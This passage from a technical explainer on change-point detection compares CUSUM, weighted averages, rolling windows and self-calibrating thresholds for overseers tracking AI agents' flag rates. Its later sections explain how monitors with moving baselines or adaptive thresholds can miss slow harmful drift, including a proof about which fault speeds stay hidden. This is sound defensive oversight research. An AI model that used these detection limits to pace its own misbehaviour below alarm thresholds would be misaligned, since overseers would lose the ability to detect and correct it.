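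*Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) gives a related method that doesn't require knowing the distribution before or after the change. It tests each candidate time for the change and keeps those it can't rule out. The test is stricter for times before which the detector would often have raised a false alarm. This correction is needed because the overseer examines the record only after an alarm, when the data already look unusual. The guarantee applies only if the alarm came after a real change.

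An overseer can use such a set to decide which observations to keep. It can safely estimate the new rate from sessions after the latest possible change time, and the old rate from sessions before the earliest. The sessions in between may belong to either period. Leaving them out of both estimates makes the estimates somewhat less precise but avoids mixing the two rates.

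## How do the three approaches compare on false alarms and detection delay?

When thresholds are set so that false alarms are equally rare, the three approaches differ less in detection delay than one would expect from their formulas. If the flag rate doubles from 1%, a well-chosen forgetting factor or rolling window takes only 10% to 15% longer than CUSUM to detect the change. The gaps become large when the change is not the size the overseer planned for, and every method is slow when flags are very rare.

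### The limit on delay

Comparing delays makes sense only at equal false-alarm rates. For a given average run length A, the best possible delay depends on how much evidence each new session provides on average. This is I = kl(p₁, p₀), the quantity used in the generalized likelihood ratio, where p₀ and p₁ are the flag rates before and after the change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the classical result, which began with Lorden's work in 1971. As false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

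ln(A)/I.

For a rise from 1% to 2%, I is 0.0039. With one false alarm per million sessions, the formula gives a detection delay of 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 sessions.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal, so its delay of about 1,800 sessions is the minimum possible at that average run length. The formula describes a limit and leaves out a constant that is large in this example.

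Most of the gap comes from the threshold. The formula sets it at ln(A), which treats every session as a separate chance for a false run of evidence to begin. But runs that begin a few sessions apart share nearly all their flags, so in this example there is only about one separate chance every 400 sessions, and a threshold of 7.8 is enough.

The formula predicts the delay added by reducing false alarms more reliably than it predicts the total delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds ln(10)/I to the delay, or about 590 sessions. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) calculates delays for normally distributed scores whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. At an average run length of 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 1,842 observations, but CUSUM takes 605.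 Raising the run length from 5,000 to 10,000 adds 122 observations, close to the 139 that the formula predicts. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) finds that the formula also predicts the added delay correctly in autocorrelated data, while its total is off by a constant amount.

Smaller changes take more sessions to detect because I shrinks roughly with the square of the change. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, I is 0.0011, so each session provides less than a third of the evidence it would after a rise to 2%.

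### Rare, serious behavior

The behavior an overseer fears most may occur in one session in 10,000 or fewer. If the rate doubles from one in 10,000, I is 0.000039, and the formula gives a delay of about 360,000 sessions at one false alarm per million sessions. CUSUM's actual delay is again shorter, at about 67,000 sessions.

| Change in flag rate | CUSUM's delay | Flags during the delay |
|---|---|---|
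| 1% to 2% | 1,800 sessions | 36 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 67,000 sessions | 13 |
| 1 to 10 in 10,000 | 4,000 sessions | 4 |

Each row assumes a CUSUM designed for that change and one false alarm per million sessions. This standard is looser for rare flags, because a million normal sessions contain 10,000 flags at a 1% rate but only 100 at a rate of one in 10,000. To get one false alarm per 10,000 normal flags in both cases, an overseer would need an average run length of 100 million sessions for the rarer behavior. Detecting a doubling of its rate would then take about 180,000 sessions.

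Whether a delay of 180,000 sessions is acceptable depends on traffic. At 1,000 sessions a day, it would last about six months. OpenAI's internal coding agents produce at least 65,000 trajectories a day, and at that volume it would last under three days. If the normal rate were one in a million, even the looser standard of one false alarm per 100 normal flags would mean a delay of 6.7 million sessions, or about 18 years at 1,000 sessions a day.

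When flags are this scarce, the wait for a true alarm can be a sizable fraction of the wait for a false one. *A Closer Look at the Equivalence of Bernoulli and Geometric CUSUM*, by Saccucci, Lucas and colleagues, gives exact results for a normal rate of 3 in 10,000 and a CUSUM designed to detect a sixfold rise. On average, the CUSUM detects a sixfold rise after 1,434 observations and a doubling after 7,946. False alarms come every 28,760 observations on average, so an overseer would wait more than a quarter as long to detect a doubling as to get a false alarm.

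For rare and serious behavior, a count of flags is useful mainly for detecting large increases or monitoring very busy systems. By the time the count shows a doubling, a dozen or more flagged sessions have already occurred, so somebody should investigate each flagged session. A graded suspicion score may provide more evidence per session than a yes-or-no flag. Drift within a single conversation is even harder to detect because a conversation contains so few observations.

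### Four rules at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose the overseer knows that the normal flag rate is 1%, sessions are independent, and the change comes at a random moment long after monitoring began. The table compares the approximate detection delays of four rules with thresholds that give about one false alarm per million sessions.

| Rule | Raises an alarm at | Delay after a rise to 2% | Delay after a jump to 5% |
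|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 2% | A sum of 7.8 | 1,700 sessions | 290 sessions |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.999 | An estimate of 1.99% | 1,900 sessions | 300 sessions |
| Rolling window | 38 flags in the last 2,000 sessions | 1,950 sessions | 450 sessions |
| Separate blocks | 34 or 35 flags in a block of 2,000 | 2,650 sessions | 1,350 sessions |

CUSUM's delay after a rise to 2% is slightly below the worst case of 1,800 because its sum is usually above zero when the change happens. For the blocks, a threshold of 34 flags would give a false alarm every 780,000 sessions and a threshold of 35 would give one every 1.4 million, so the delays are interpolated between the two.

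The block rule is slowest because it checks the count only at the end of each block. A block that contains the change also mixes old and new behavior, so a rise to 2% often goes undetected until the next block ends. After a jump to 5%, the extra flags are obvious long before the 2,000th session, but the rule doesn't check the count until then. Checking after every session would remove much of this delay and add almost no false alarms.

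The weighted average does well partly because λ = 0.999 happens to suit a doubling. With λ = 0.99 and the same false-alarm rate, the delay would be about 280 sessions after a jump to 5% but almost 9,000 after a rise to 2%. With λ = 0.9999, it would be about 600 sessions for the jump to 5% and 2,600 for the rise to 2%. The best window also depends on the size of the change, which the overseer doesn't know, as Shin and colleagues note for likelihood-ratio detectors.

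A CUSUM designed for 5% would detect a jump to 5% after about 215 sessions, compared with 290 for one designed for 2%, but it would need more than 5,000 to detect a rise to 2%. The version designed for 2% is the safer choice, since it takes only about 75 sessions longer to detect a jump to 5%. With the more conservative threshold of 13.8, it would detect that jump after about 550 sessions.

The distribution of a weighted average of rare flags has a longer upper tail than a bell curve, so a threshold based on a bell curve would be too low, at about 1.85% instead of 1.99%. False alarms would then come roughly every 220,000 sessions instead of every million.

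These results are for a sudden change. If the flag rate rose steadily from 1% to 2% over 10,000 sessions, the CUSUM designed for 2% would typically raise an alarm about 7,500 sessions into the rise. Most of that delay is unavoidable, because for the first few thousand sessions the rate is barely above normal.

### What published comparisons add

Research on normally distributed scores finds a somewhat larger advantage for CUSUM. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) cites a result that even the best-tuned weighted average takes 23% longer to detect a change than CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts.

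The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less. For a mean shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the calculated worst-case delay was 605 observations for CUSUM and 684 for Shiryaev–Roberts. When the change came after many false alarms and restarts, Shiryaev–Roberts was slightly faster, at 516 observations against 531 for CUSUM. For a shift of a full standard deviation, the two differed by less than one observation on either measure.

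*Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM* (Mousavi and Reynolds, 2008) compares blocks of 100 observations with CUSUM for flags with a normal rate of 1%. Neighboring observations are slightly dependent, with a correlation of 0.05. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm.

| Rule | No change | 1.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
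| Blocks of 100, checked at the end | 16,957 | 4,226 | 1,679 | 190 | 96 |
| Blocks of 100, alarm at the fifth flag | 16,936 | 4,210 | 1,658 | 161 | 57 |
| CUSUM designed for 2.5% | 16,978 | 2,351 | 848 | 140 | 58 |
| CUSUM designed for 4% | 17,046 | 3,155 | 1,102 | 133 | 51 |

Both versions of CUSUM detect a small rise much faster than the block rule does. At 2%, the block rule takes about twice as long as the CUSUM designed for 2.5%. At 10%, the difference nearly disappears if the block rule can raise an alarm before the block ends. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that grouping observations also slows CUSUM, so an overseer who receives sessions one at a time should update the sum after each one.

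Correlation between observations can matter more than the choice of rule. Mousavi and Reynolds first set thresholds for independent observations, then raised the correlation between neighboring observations to 0.20. The average run length before a false alarm fell from 29,249 to 6,988 for CUSUM and from 29,135 to 6,000 for the block method. Raising the thresholds restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. A CUSUM that uses the probability of each flag given the previous observation recovers some of the lost speed. At a correlation of 0.20 and matched false-alarm rates, it detected a rise in the flag rate to 2% after 897 observations, compared with 1,115 for the ordinary CUSUM.

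*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* ranks the methods differently. It simulated how quickly different charts would detect a change in how often medical practices order unnecessary bone scans. A weighted average took 5.5 quarters, CUSUM 6.7, and a chart of separate periods 23. This is compatible with the proof that CUSUM is optimal, because the proof covers only the worst-case delay for the change that CUSUM was designed to detect, at equal average run lengths. A weighted average can do better for a change of another size or on another measure of delay.

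Starting conditions can also distort a comparison. Saccucci and colleagues examine claims that a CUSUM updated with the number of passes between flags is better than one updated after every observation. The two are mathematically equivalent, but the first normally starts with its sum above zero. In one published comparison, this hidden head start made its delay appear to be 1,018 observations instead of 1,514.

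An overseer can give the sum a head start when a change is especially likely, such as just after a release. In an example with a normal rate of 1%, starting the sum at half its threshold cut the delay in detecting an immediate rise to 2% from 952 observations to 664. It reduced the average run length before a false alarm by only 5%, from 29,249 observations to 27,880. The head start helps only if the change is present at the start or soon after, because the sum otherwise falls back toward zero.

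### Why a repeated 5% test is not a 5% guarantee

Many monitoring programs run an ordinary significance test every day and raise an alarm when the result is significant at 5%. The 5% is the chance of a false alarm on one day. If the tests use separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That is 79% after 30 days, and the average run length is only 20 days.

When successive tests share most of their data, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows. Suppose the overseer tests the last 2,000 sessions after each new one, and the true flag rate is a steady 1%. A one-sided 5% test requires at least 29 flags, since a threshold of 28 would be reached by chance slightly more than 5% of the time. Only about 3.4% of windows contain 29 or more flags, but as sessions enter and leave the window, the count reaches 29 about once every 18,000 sessions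 on average. At 1,000 sessions a day, the chance of a false alarm within a month is about 80%. The rolling-window rule in the comparison above therefore requires 38 flags instead of 29.

Repeated testing also explains how a rolling test could raise an alarm on 75% of drift-free streams in one experiment on changes in scoring. Using the entire record at each test doesn't fix this. Ten evenly spaced tests on a growing record raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% for a single test to about 19%, and if the tests continue forever, a false alarm is certain.

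A valid sequential rule allows for all these looks when it sets the threshold. The overseer still has to choose between limiting how often false alarms occur and limiting the chance that one ever does. For many detectors, including CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with independent observations, the waiting time for a false alarm is roughly exponential when alarms are rare. The chance of one within m sessions is then about

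1 − e^(−m/A).

With an average run length of a million sessions, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 100,000 sessions, 50% in the first 700,000, and 63% in the first million. A false alarm is practically certain if monitoring continues long enough.

A 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm is much stricter. Saha and Ramdas point out that when the overseer doesn't know the normal rate, a system's behavior after a change could also be the normal behavior of another system. The detector has to stay silent forever on at least 95% of such systems, so it also has some chance of never detecting a real change. Its average delay is therefore infinite, even if it usually detects changes quickly. A useful measure of speed for this kind of detector is the number of sessions within which it detects a change with high probability.

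### Watching many scores

False alarms also accumulate across scores. If an overseer runs 50 independent detectors and each has an average run length of a million sessions, the first false alarm comes after about 20,000 sessions on average. To restore a combined run length of a million sessions, each detector needs a run length of 50 million. For the rise from 1% to 2%, this change adds ln(50)/I to the delay, or about 1,000 sessions.

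The equivalent for significance tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error probability by the number of tests. It limits false alarms even if the scores are related, but it can then be stricter than necessary. Correcting for the number of scores doesn't account for repeated testing over time, so an overseer who tests 50 scores every day has to correct for both.

### Thirty days without drift

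In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Raj Shekhar Singh (2026) measured how often five common detectors raise false alarms in daily use. He used Adult Income, a standard dataset with 14 features describing people, such as their age. Each simulated day, the detectors compared a random batch of its records with the full dataset, so every alarm was false. Singh repeated each 30-day simulation five times.

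The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30, for five detectors. The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of records in each of ten bins. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones. The third detector is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measure the distance between whole distributions.

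| Batch size | PSI | Adversarial validation | KS | LSDD | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The PSI results show the danger of a fixed threshold that takes no account of batch size. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares in bin i, the index is

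PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

Random differences between the shares make every term positive, so they add up instead of canceling out. With ten bins, no drift and a large reference dataset, the average PSI for one feature is about 9/n, where n is the batch size. That is about 0.18 for a batch of 50 records, close to the common alarm threshold of 0.2 that Singh used, and about 0.045 for a batch of 200.

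The other detectors' low counts are harder to interpret. A single test at the 5% level should give 1.5 alarm days in 30 by chance, and testing all 14 features separately at that level should give about 15 if the features are independent. The KS test gave at most 0.4, so the procedure was evidently much stricter than its nominal level. The simulations also covered only five runs of 30 days, so a detector with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to about 2% a day, or one every 50 days.

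Singh then increased people's recorded ages gradually over ten days, with batches of 200. When the total shift was 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the drift days, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and adversarial validation on 46%. The KS test took two days to raise its first alarm. MMD raised none, so its low false-alarm count doesn't make it a good detector. When the total shift was 5 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the days and LSDD on 8%.

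The study's data do not support its conclusion that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. The false alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for all three detectors and every batch size. The corrected threshold is also given as about 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The detection results cover only the uncorrected tests. The study is good evidence that PSI is unreliable in small batches, but it provides little evidence about the benefits or drawbacks of Bonferroni correction.

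Nobody knows for certain when most recorded data streams changed, so false alarms in them are hard to tell from correct detections. For example, some of the apparent false alarms in Prati and de Faria's electricity and airline records were probably responses to real drift. A ranking that counted them all as errors would favor insensitive detectors. Although recorded streams seem more realistic, an overseer can get more relevant evidence by simulating normal sessions that cluster the way its own do, measuring the false-alarm rate, and then adding changes of known size to measure the detection delay.

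### Choosing a method

Methods that require less knowledge in advance usually take longer to detect a change. The likelihood-ratio test with unknown rates and ADWIN both did worse than CUSUM on the rise from 1% to 2%. The comparison is not exact, because the first two methods limit the chance of any false alarm over a whole record. But CUSUM's speed depends on knowing the normal rate and guessing the new one reasonably well.

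An overseer who can make that guess has good reason to use CUSUM for alarms and a forgetting factor or window to estimate the current rate. The table also covers cases where the overseer knows less.

| Method | Drift it suits | What the overseer must specify | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average with a forgetting factor | Gradual change or random wandering; sudden change of roughly known size | λ, the normal rate and a threshold | Slow if λ suits a different size of change |
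| Rolling window | Recurring drift, if the window covers the full cycle; sudden change of roughly known size | Length, the normal rate and a threshold | Mistakes part of a longer cycle for a change |
| Separate blocks | Large, sudden change | Block length, the normal rate and a threshold | Waits for the end of a block; mixes old and new behavior |
| ADWIN | Sudden or gradual change in common events | An accepted error probability | Misses changes in rare flags |
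| CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts | Sudden, lasting change in a known direction | The normal rate, a likely new rate and a threshold | Very slow for smaller changes than planned; too many false alarms if the normal rate is wrong |
| Generalized likelihood ratio | Sudden change of unknown size | A model of the scores and an accepted error probability | Slower than a well-designed CUSUM; treats phases of a cycle as changes |
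| Bayesian online detection | Repeated sudden changes | How often changes occur and a plausible starting rate | Gives misleading probabilities if sessions are dependent |
| E-detector | Sudden change when little is known about the distribution of scores | Usually an upper limit on the normal average, and a betting rule | Slower because its threshold is conservative; loses its guarantee if the limit is wrong |

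## What does a monitor miss when its baseline follows the system?

Most of these comparisons assumed that the agent's normal flag rate stays the same. If the agent keeps learning, or its users keep giving it new tasks, the overseer's estimate of that rate goes out of date. The overseer then has to choose between a fixed baseline and one that moves with the agent.

Suppose the flag rate climbs steadily from 1% to 2% over 100,000 sessions. An overseer with a moving baseline compares the last 2,000 sessions with the 10,000 before them. The midpoints of these two groups are 6,000 sessions apart, so their flag rates differ by only 0.06 percentage points on average. Chance alone typically moves the rate over 2,000 sessions by at least 0.22 points, so the overseer sees nothing unusual at any stage of the climb.

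A baseline fixed at 1% would show the whole rise, but it would show the same rise if the agent had learned to use a harmless new tool that the checker often flags. Every such improvement would set off alarms until someone changed the baseline.

### Agents that keep learning

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tried both kinds of baseline on five simulated agents, each running on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini with a memory of questions and answers. The agents asked one another about 50 facts, 10 of which changed from time to time, so they had to keep learning. When they did not replace old answers in memory, their accuracy on the changing facts fell to about 20%, no better than guessing.

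The method summarizes all the agents' answers at each iteration as one number, chosen so that iterations with similar answers get similar numbers. It raises an alarm when this number falls outside limits set a certain number of standard deviations from the mean of a reference window. When the window was fixed at iterations 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and set off repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With a moving window of the last 200 iterations, it stayed mostly within the limits.

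This comparison shows graphs of a simulated system but gives no alarm counts. Helm and colleagues also calculated the numbers from the whole record at once, including later iterations that an overseer watching live would not yet have. But the reason for the difference is simple enough that it should apply more widely.

Suppose a score rises permanently by δ and the baseline is the average of the previous w scores. After j more scores, a fraction j/w of the baseline comes from after the change, so the expected gap between new scores and the baseline is

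δ(1 − j/w).

After w scores the gap is zero. Helm and colleagues prove that the alarm probability is then the same as before the change, provided that scores are independent and only their level has changed. Switching to CUSUM doesn't solve the problem, because the gaps it adds up total only about δw/2. If the flag rate rises from 1% to 2% and the baseline covers 10,000 sessions, the agent produces about 50 more flags than the moving baseline predicts, however long the rate stays at 2%. Against a fixed baseline, the excess grows by 10 flags every 1,000 sessions.

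Helm and colleagues find, in simulations and a proof, that a monitor with a moving baseline can miss deliberate harmful change if the change is slow enough. They conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every such change, but their proof covers only the fixed and moving baselines they studied.

### How a rolling reference loses its signal

Fernandez (2026) measured this effect in *From Admission to Invariants*, using simulated agents that choose among six tools and can delegate tasks. In one scenario, the share of low-risk tools fell gradually from 75% to 15% over 250 steps, while medium-risk tools rose from 20% to 75%. No single action broke a rule, so a rule-based check found no violations.

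A rolling detector compared the agent's recent tool choices with the agent's own history, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Another detector compared the agent with a snapshot that Fernandez froze after the first 50 steps. Its score combined the divergence from the snapshot, the average risk of the tools, and the depth of delegation.

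| What drifted | Rolling score, peak | Rolling score, end | Frozen-snapshot score, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 0.388 | 0.270 | 0.217 |
| Depth of delegation | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.389 |
| Choice of tools, after a simulated change of context | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.213 |

In the first scenario, the rolling score fell by 30% over the last 38 steps, even though the agent was still moving away from its original behavior. Its new choices had entered the history and made later ones look normal.

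The evidence for the size of the effect is weak. Each scenario was a single run without a live language model, and comparing the highest score with the last one exaggerates the fall if the scores are noisy. The rolling score ended above the frozen one in two of the three scenarios, but the two scales differ too much for this comparison to mean much. In the delegation scenario, the rolling detector did not measure delegation, so its low score is weak evidence about the choice of baseline. Fernandez expects the rolling score to approach zero in a long deployment but gives no rolling scores for the 1,000-step runs.

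### A threshold that recalibrates itself

A monitor can also absorb change by adjusting its threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) introduced a popular method of this kind for prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the right answer a chosen share of the time. The method widens the next sets if recent ones have missed too often and narrows them if recent ones have missed too rarely. This keeps the long-run miss rate on target even when the data shift.

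Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out what happens when a monitor applies the same rule to its alarm threshold. Here the monitored score is graded, such as a suspicion score measured in standard deviations. Let eₜ be 1 if score t is above the threshold qₜ and sets off an alarm, and 0 otherwise. The threshold then changes by

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where α is the desired alarm rate and η is the gain, which controls how fast the threshold adapts. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, every alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and every quiet observation lowers it by 0.005.

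Adding up these changes over n observations gives

number of alarms − αn = (final threshold − initial threshold)/η.

If the threshold stays within a range of width 2, the right-hand side is at most 40, so over 10,000 observations the alarm rate is within 0.4 percentage points of 10%. This holds for any scores, including those of a system that is getting steadily worse. An overseer who sees a 10% alarm rate can therefore tell that the threshold is adapting properly, but not whether the system is behaving well.

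Suppose every score rises by δ and stays there. To count the extra alarms this causes, compare two copies of the monitor that receive the same random noise, where only the second also receives the step. Relative to the new level of its scores, the second copy's threshold starts δ too low. Whenever a score falls between the two relative thresholds, only the second copy raises an alarm. Its threshold then rises by η(1 − α) while the first copy's falls by ηα, so the gap shrinks by η. Closing the whole gap takes about δ/η extra alarms, after which both copies behave alike.

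With η = 0.05, a step of 1 gives 20 extra alarms, whether the fault lasts a day or a year. In Atarmla's simulations, all 50 runs gave exactly 20. For a step of size δ, the count is exactly δ/η when δ is a multiple of η, and otherwise within one alarm of it. If the noise follows a bell curve, about half of the extra alarms come in the first 50 observations, which would normally produce only five alarms. An alert overseer could notice this burst, but anyone who looked a few thousand observations later would find a normal alarm rate.

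**A steady ramp.** Suppose the scores instead rise by c per observation. The threshold has to rise at the same average speed to keep up, and its average rise is η times the difference between the alarm rate and α. The alarm rate is therefore

α + c/η.

For c = 0.001, the alarm rate rises from 10% to 12% and stays there. After 8,000 observations, the scores are eight standard deviations above their starting point, and nearly all of them would exceed a fixed threshold. Over the same period, the adapting threshold produces only about 160 extra alarms, spread thinly throughout. The formula stops working at c = 0.045, where the predicted alarm rate reaches 100%, because the threshold can't rise any faster.

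The overseer can choose the gain, but any choice has a cost.

| Gain η | Extra alarms after a harmless step of 1 | Ramp that raises the alarm rate by only 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0002 per observation |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.001 per observation |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.004 per observation |

A high gain gets the monitor over legitimate changes quickly, but it also hides faster faults.

An overseer can detect a ramp that raises the alarm rate by two percentage points if it correctly estimates how much the rate normally varies. Alarms from an adapting threshold are much more regular than independent ones, because each alarm makes the next less likely. In the simulations, the alarm rate over 800 observations typically varied by 0.4 percentage points, while the usual formula for independent alarms gives 1.06. Atarmla compared a detector based on the 0.4 figure with one based on the usual formula,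 and neither gave a false alarm in 40 runs. When a ramp raised the alarm rate by 1.2 points, the first detector caught it in every run and the second in none. When the increase was 2 points, the second detector caught it in 97% of runs.

These results assume independent noise, and the simulations test the update rule rather than a deployed AI system. The formula for the total number of alarms holds without that assumption. It also shows that the monitor already stores evidence of a slow fault, because the threshold rises with the scores. An overseer who logs the threshold can therefore see drift that does not show up in the alarm rate.

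### Faults at up to twice the tolerated speed

Atarmla proves a limit that applies to every monitor that has to tolerate drift, whatever statistic it uses, so a different update rule would not remove the problem entirely.

Suppose each score is the sum of legitimate drift, a fault and random noise. The overseer requires a false-alarm probability below 5% for any legitimate drift that moves by at most v per observation, in either direction. Let θ be any fault that starts at zero and moves by at most 2v per observation.

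1. The legitimate drift might happen to be −θ/2. It moves by at most v per observation, so the monitor has to tolerate it.
2. The scores are then −θ/2 + θ + noise, which equals θ/2 + noise.
3. A healthy system whose legitimate drift is θ/2 would produce scores with exactly the same distribution, and the monitor has to tolerate that drift too.
4. The monitor raises an alarm on the healthy system less than 5% of the time, so it does the same on the faulty one.

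Suppose an overseer tolerates changes in the flag rate of up to 0.1 percentage points per 10,000 sessions. Over 50,000 sessions, a fault adds 1 point while a real improvement removes 0.5. The rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, which harmless drift alone could also cause. More data will not distinguish the two cases, and neither will an e-process, because its guarantee against false alarms would have to cover the same harmless drift.

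The difference between two tolerated drifts cannot change faster than 2v, so this argument does not show that a monitor would miss faster faults. Atarmla leaves open how well any monitor could detect a fault just above that limit.

The factor of two is a worst case, because it requires a legitimate drift that offsets half the fault. Without legitimate drift, the proof shows only that faults moving at up to v can stay hidden. A fault at 1.5v would then move the scores faster than any healthy system could, and a monitor could detect it if it lasted long enough. Atarmla accepts that detection may be possible on average if offsetting drifts are rare, but argues that a certificate of safety has to cover every drift it allows.

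The result also depends on tolerating drift in both directions. If the overseer accepts a falling flag rate but treats any rise as suspicious, a fault that raises the rate can go undetected only while it does so at v or less and a real improvement cancels it out. An overseer with no reason to expect harmless increases should therefore not allow for them.

The proof also assumes that the monitor receives only this score. Two agents with the same flag rate may behave very differently in their flagged sessions, and someone who reads the transcripts may be able to tell which one is faulty.

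### What a fixed reference costs

A fixed reference avoids contamination, but it can still miss changes. Some of the evidence on this comes from conformal test martingales, which apply the betting approach behind e-processes to ranks. The standard version ranks each new score among all earlier ones and bets that the ranks will be unusual. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) explain in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that scores from after a change gradually enter the comparison group and make later ones look typical. If the change comes after 1,000 scores, half the group is new once another 1,000 have arrived. Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that the problem is worst for early changes, because there are fewer old scores to dilute the new ones.

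Both papers keep the reference sample fixed. The difficulty is that the sample may be slightly unrepresentative, and a monitor that treats it as exact will eventually mistake this error for a change. Liu and colleagues allow for the error by subtracting a margin from every bet. For n reference scores and a 5% chance that the margin is too small, one version of it is

√(ln(40)/(2n)).

This is 0.043 for 1,000 scores, on a scale where ranks run from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve and rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, their average rank rises by only 0.028. The bets then lose money on average, so waiting longer doesn't help. The reference would need more than about 2,300 scores before evidence of this change could build up.

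For larger changes, a fixed reference can work well even after a long quiet period. Liu and colleagues simulated a rise of one standard deviation. An earlier fixed-reference method took a median of 24 observations to detect the rise when it came at the start, but 216 when it came after 4,000 normal observations, because the method's bets had lost money during those observations. The new method reserves some money for bets that start later. It detected 90% of the late changes within 72 observations, while the earlier method needed 245. Across the simulated data, which included gradual drifts, the new method was two to four times as fast as the earlier one at detecting the changes that came latest.

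Kuang and Xia avoid the margin by calculating the exact probability of each rank given the earlier ones. But a long run of high ranks might mean only that the reference scores happened to be low, so each new observation becomes weaker evidence of change. If the change was present from the start, the expected signal per observation has halved once there are as many new scores as reference scores. They also prove that a reference of a given size limits the detection rate of every method that assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores.

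Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gives another example of slow drift that escaped detection. Hong gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and monitored how badly a model predicted the next reading. The detectors went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it as the drift rate passed a sharp threshold. Atarmla interprets this as absorption by an adaptive monitor, but Hong's detectors used a fixed baseline from before the drift. Each episode ended at most 700 steps after the drift began, so slow drift stayed small. The experiment is better evidence that a fixed baseline needs enough time and signal to work. At one drift rate, for example, one robot fell about 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had raised an alarm.

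### Keeping both baselines

An overseer can keep a fixed reference alongside the moving baseline. An alarm from the moving baseline means that something changed recently, while an alarm from the fixed reference means that the agent no longer resembles the system somebody originally examined, even if it changed slowly.

In the example where the flag rate climbs from 1% to 2% over 100,000 sessions, the moving baseline never shows a clear difference. The rolling-window rule from the earlier comparison would probably raise an alarm well before the rate reached 2%, because its threshold of 38 flags in 2,000 sessions is fixed and based on the original 1%. Using the fixed threshold alongside the moving baseline would also help with a model that a company retrains every few hours.

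This doesn't contradict Atarmla's proof, because the fixed baseline is allowed to raise an alarm at legitimate drift. In return for the extra detection, the overseer has to review some harmless changes. The reference also has to stay comparable over the years, and a change in the checker can shift new scores but not the stored ones. *Who Drifted* (2026) therefore proposes a frozen set of human-labeled examples, unaffected by drift in the monitored system.

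### Limiting total movement

The overseer can also let the baseline move freely up to a limit B, then require a human review before it moves further. By Atarmla's argument, if legitimate drift may not exceed B in total, each half of a hidden fault must also stay within B, so a hidden fault can be no larger than 2B. Without the limit, a slow fault could grow indefinitely.

Suppose the overseer tolerates 0.1 percentage points of drift per 10,000 sessions and requires a review whenever the flag rate has moved 0.5 points from the reference. A fault could then raise the flag rate by at most about 0.5 points unnoticed, or by 1 point if a real improvement offset half of the increase. Harmless drift at the maximum tolerated rate would trigger a review every 50,000 sessions, or every 50 days at 1,000 sessions a day. The 0.5-point limit shouldn't be much lower, because a rate measured over 10,000 sessions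 is typically off by 0.1 points or more.

For a self-calibrating monitor, the overseer can apply the limit to the threshold. With a gain of 0.05, Atarmla's threshold typically varied by 0.11 when nothing had changed, so a limit of 1 would rarely cause a needless review. A ramp of 0.001 per observation would reach that limit after roughly 1,000 observations.

If the reviewer approves the new behavior and makes it the reference, the rate can rise another 0.5 points unnoticed. After ten approvals, it could be 5 points higher, although each step looked small. Mentions of goblins built up in OpenAI's models in a similar way. The reviewer should therefore compare the agent with the original reference as well as the last approved one, and read flagged sessions instead of judging by the rate alone.

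### Allowing for less drift

The hidden faults exist because the overseer has agreed to tolerate certain changes, so specifying those changes more precisely leaves fewer faults hidden. If developers declare every update, the overseer can tolerate changes on those dates and none in between. A lasting fault that begins between updates can then no longer be mistaken for legitimate drift, though a small one may still take a long time to detect.

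How much this helps depends on the system. An outside overseer can't rely on announcements, because many apparent changes to commercial endpoints went unexplained. The developer's own staff, though, can log every change to the weights, instructions and tools. But an agent that learns through its memory keeps changing between releases, and a model retrained every five hours leaves only short periods between declared updates. A fault can also arrive with a legitimate update, as when Anthropic told Claude Code to write more briefly on the day it released a new model.

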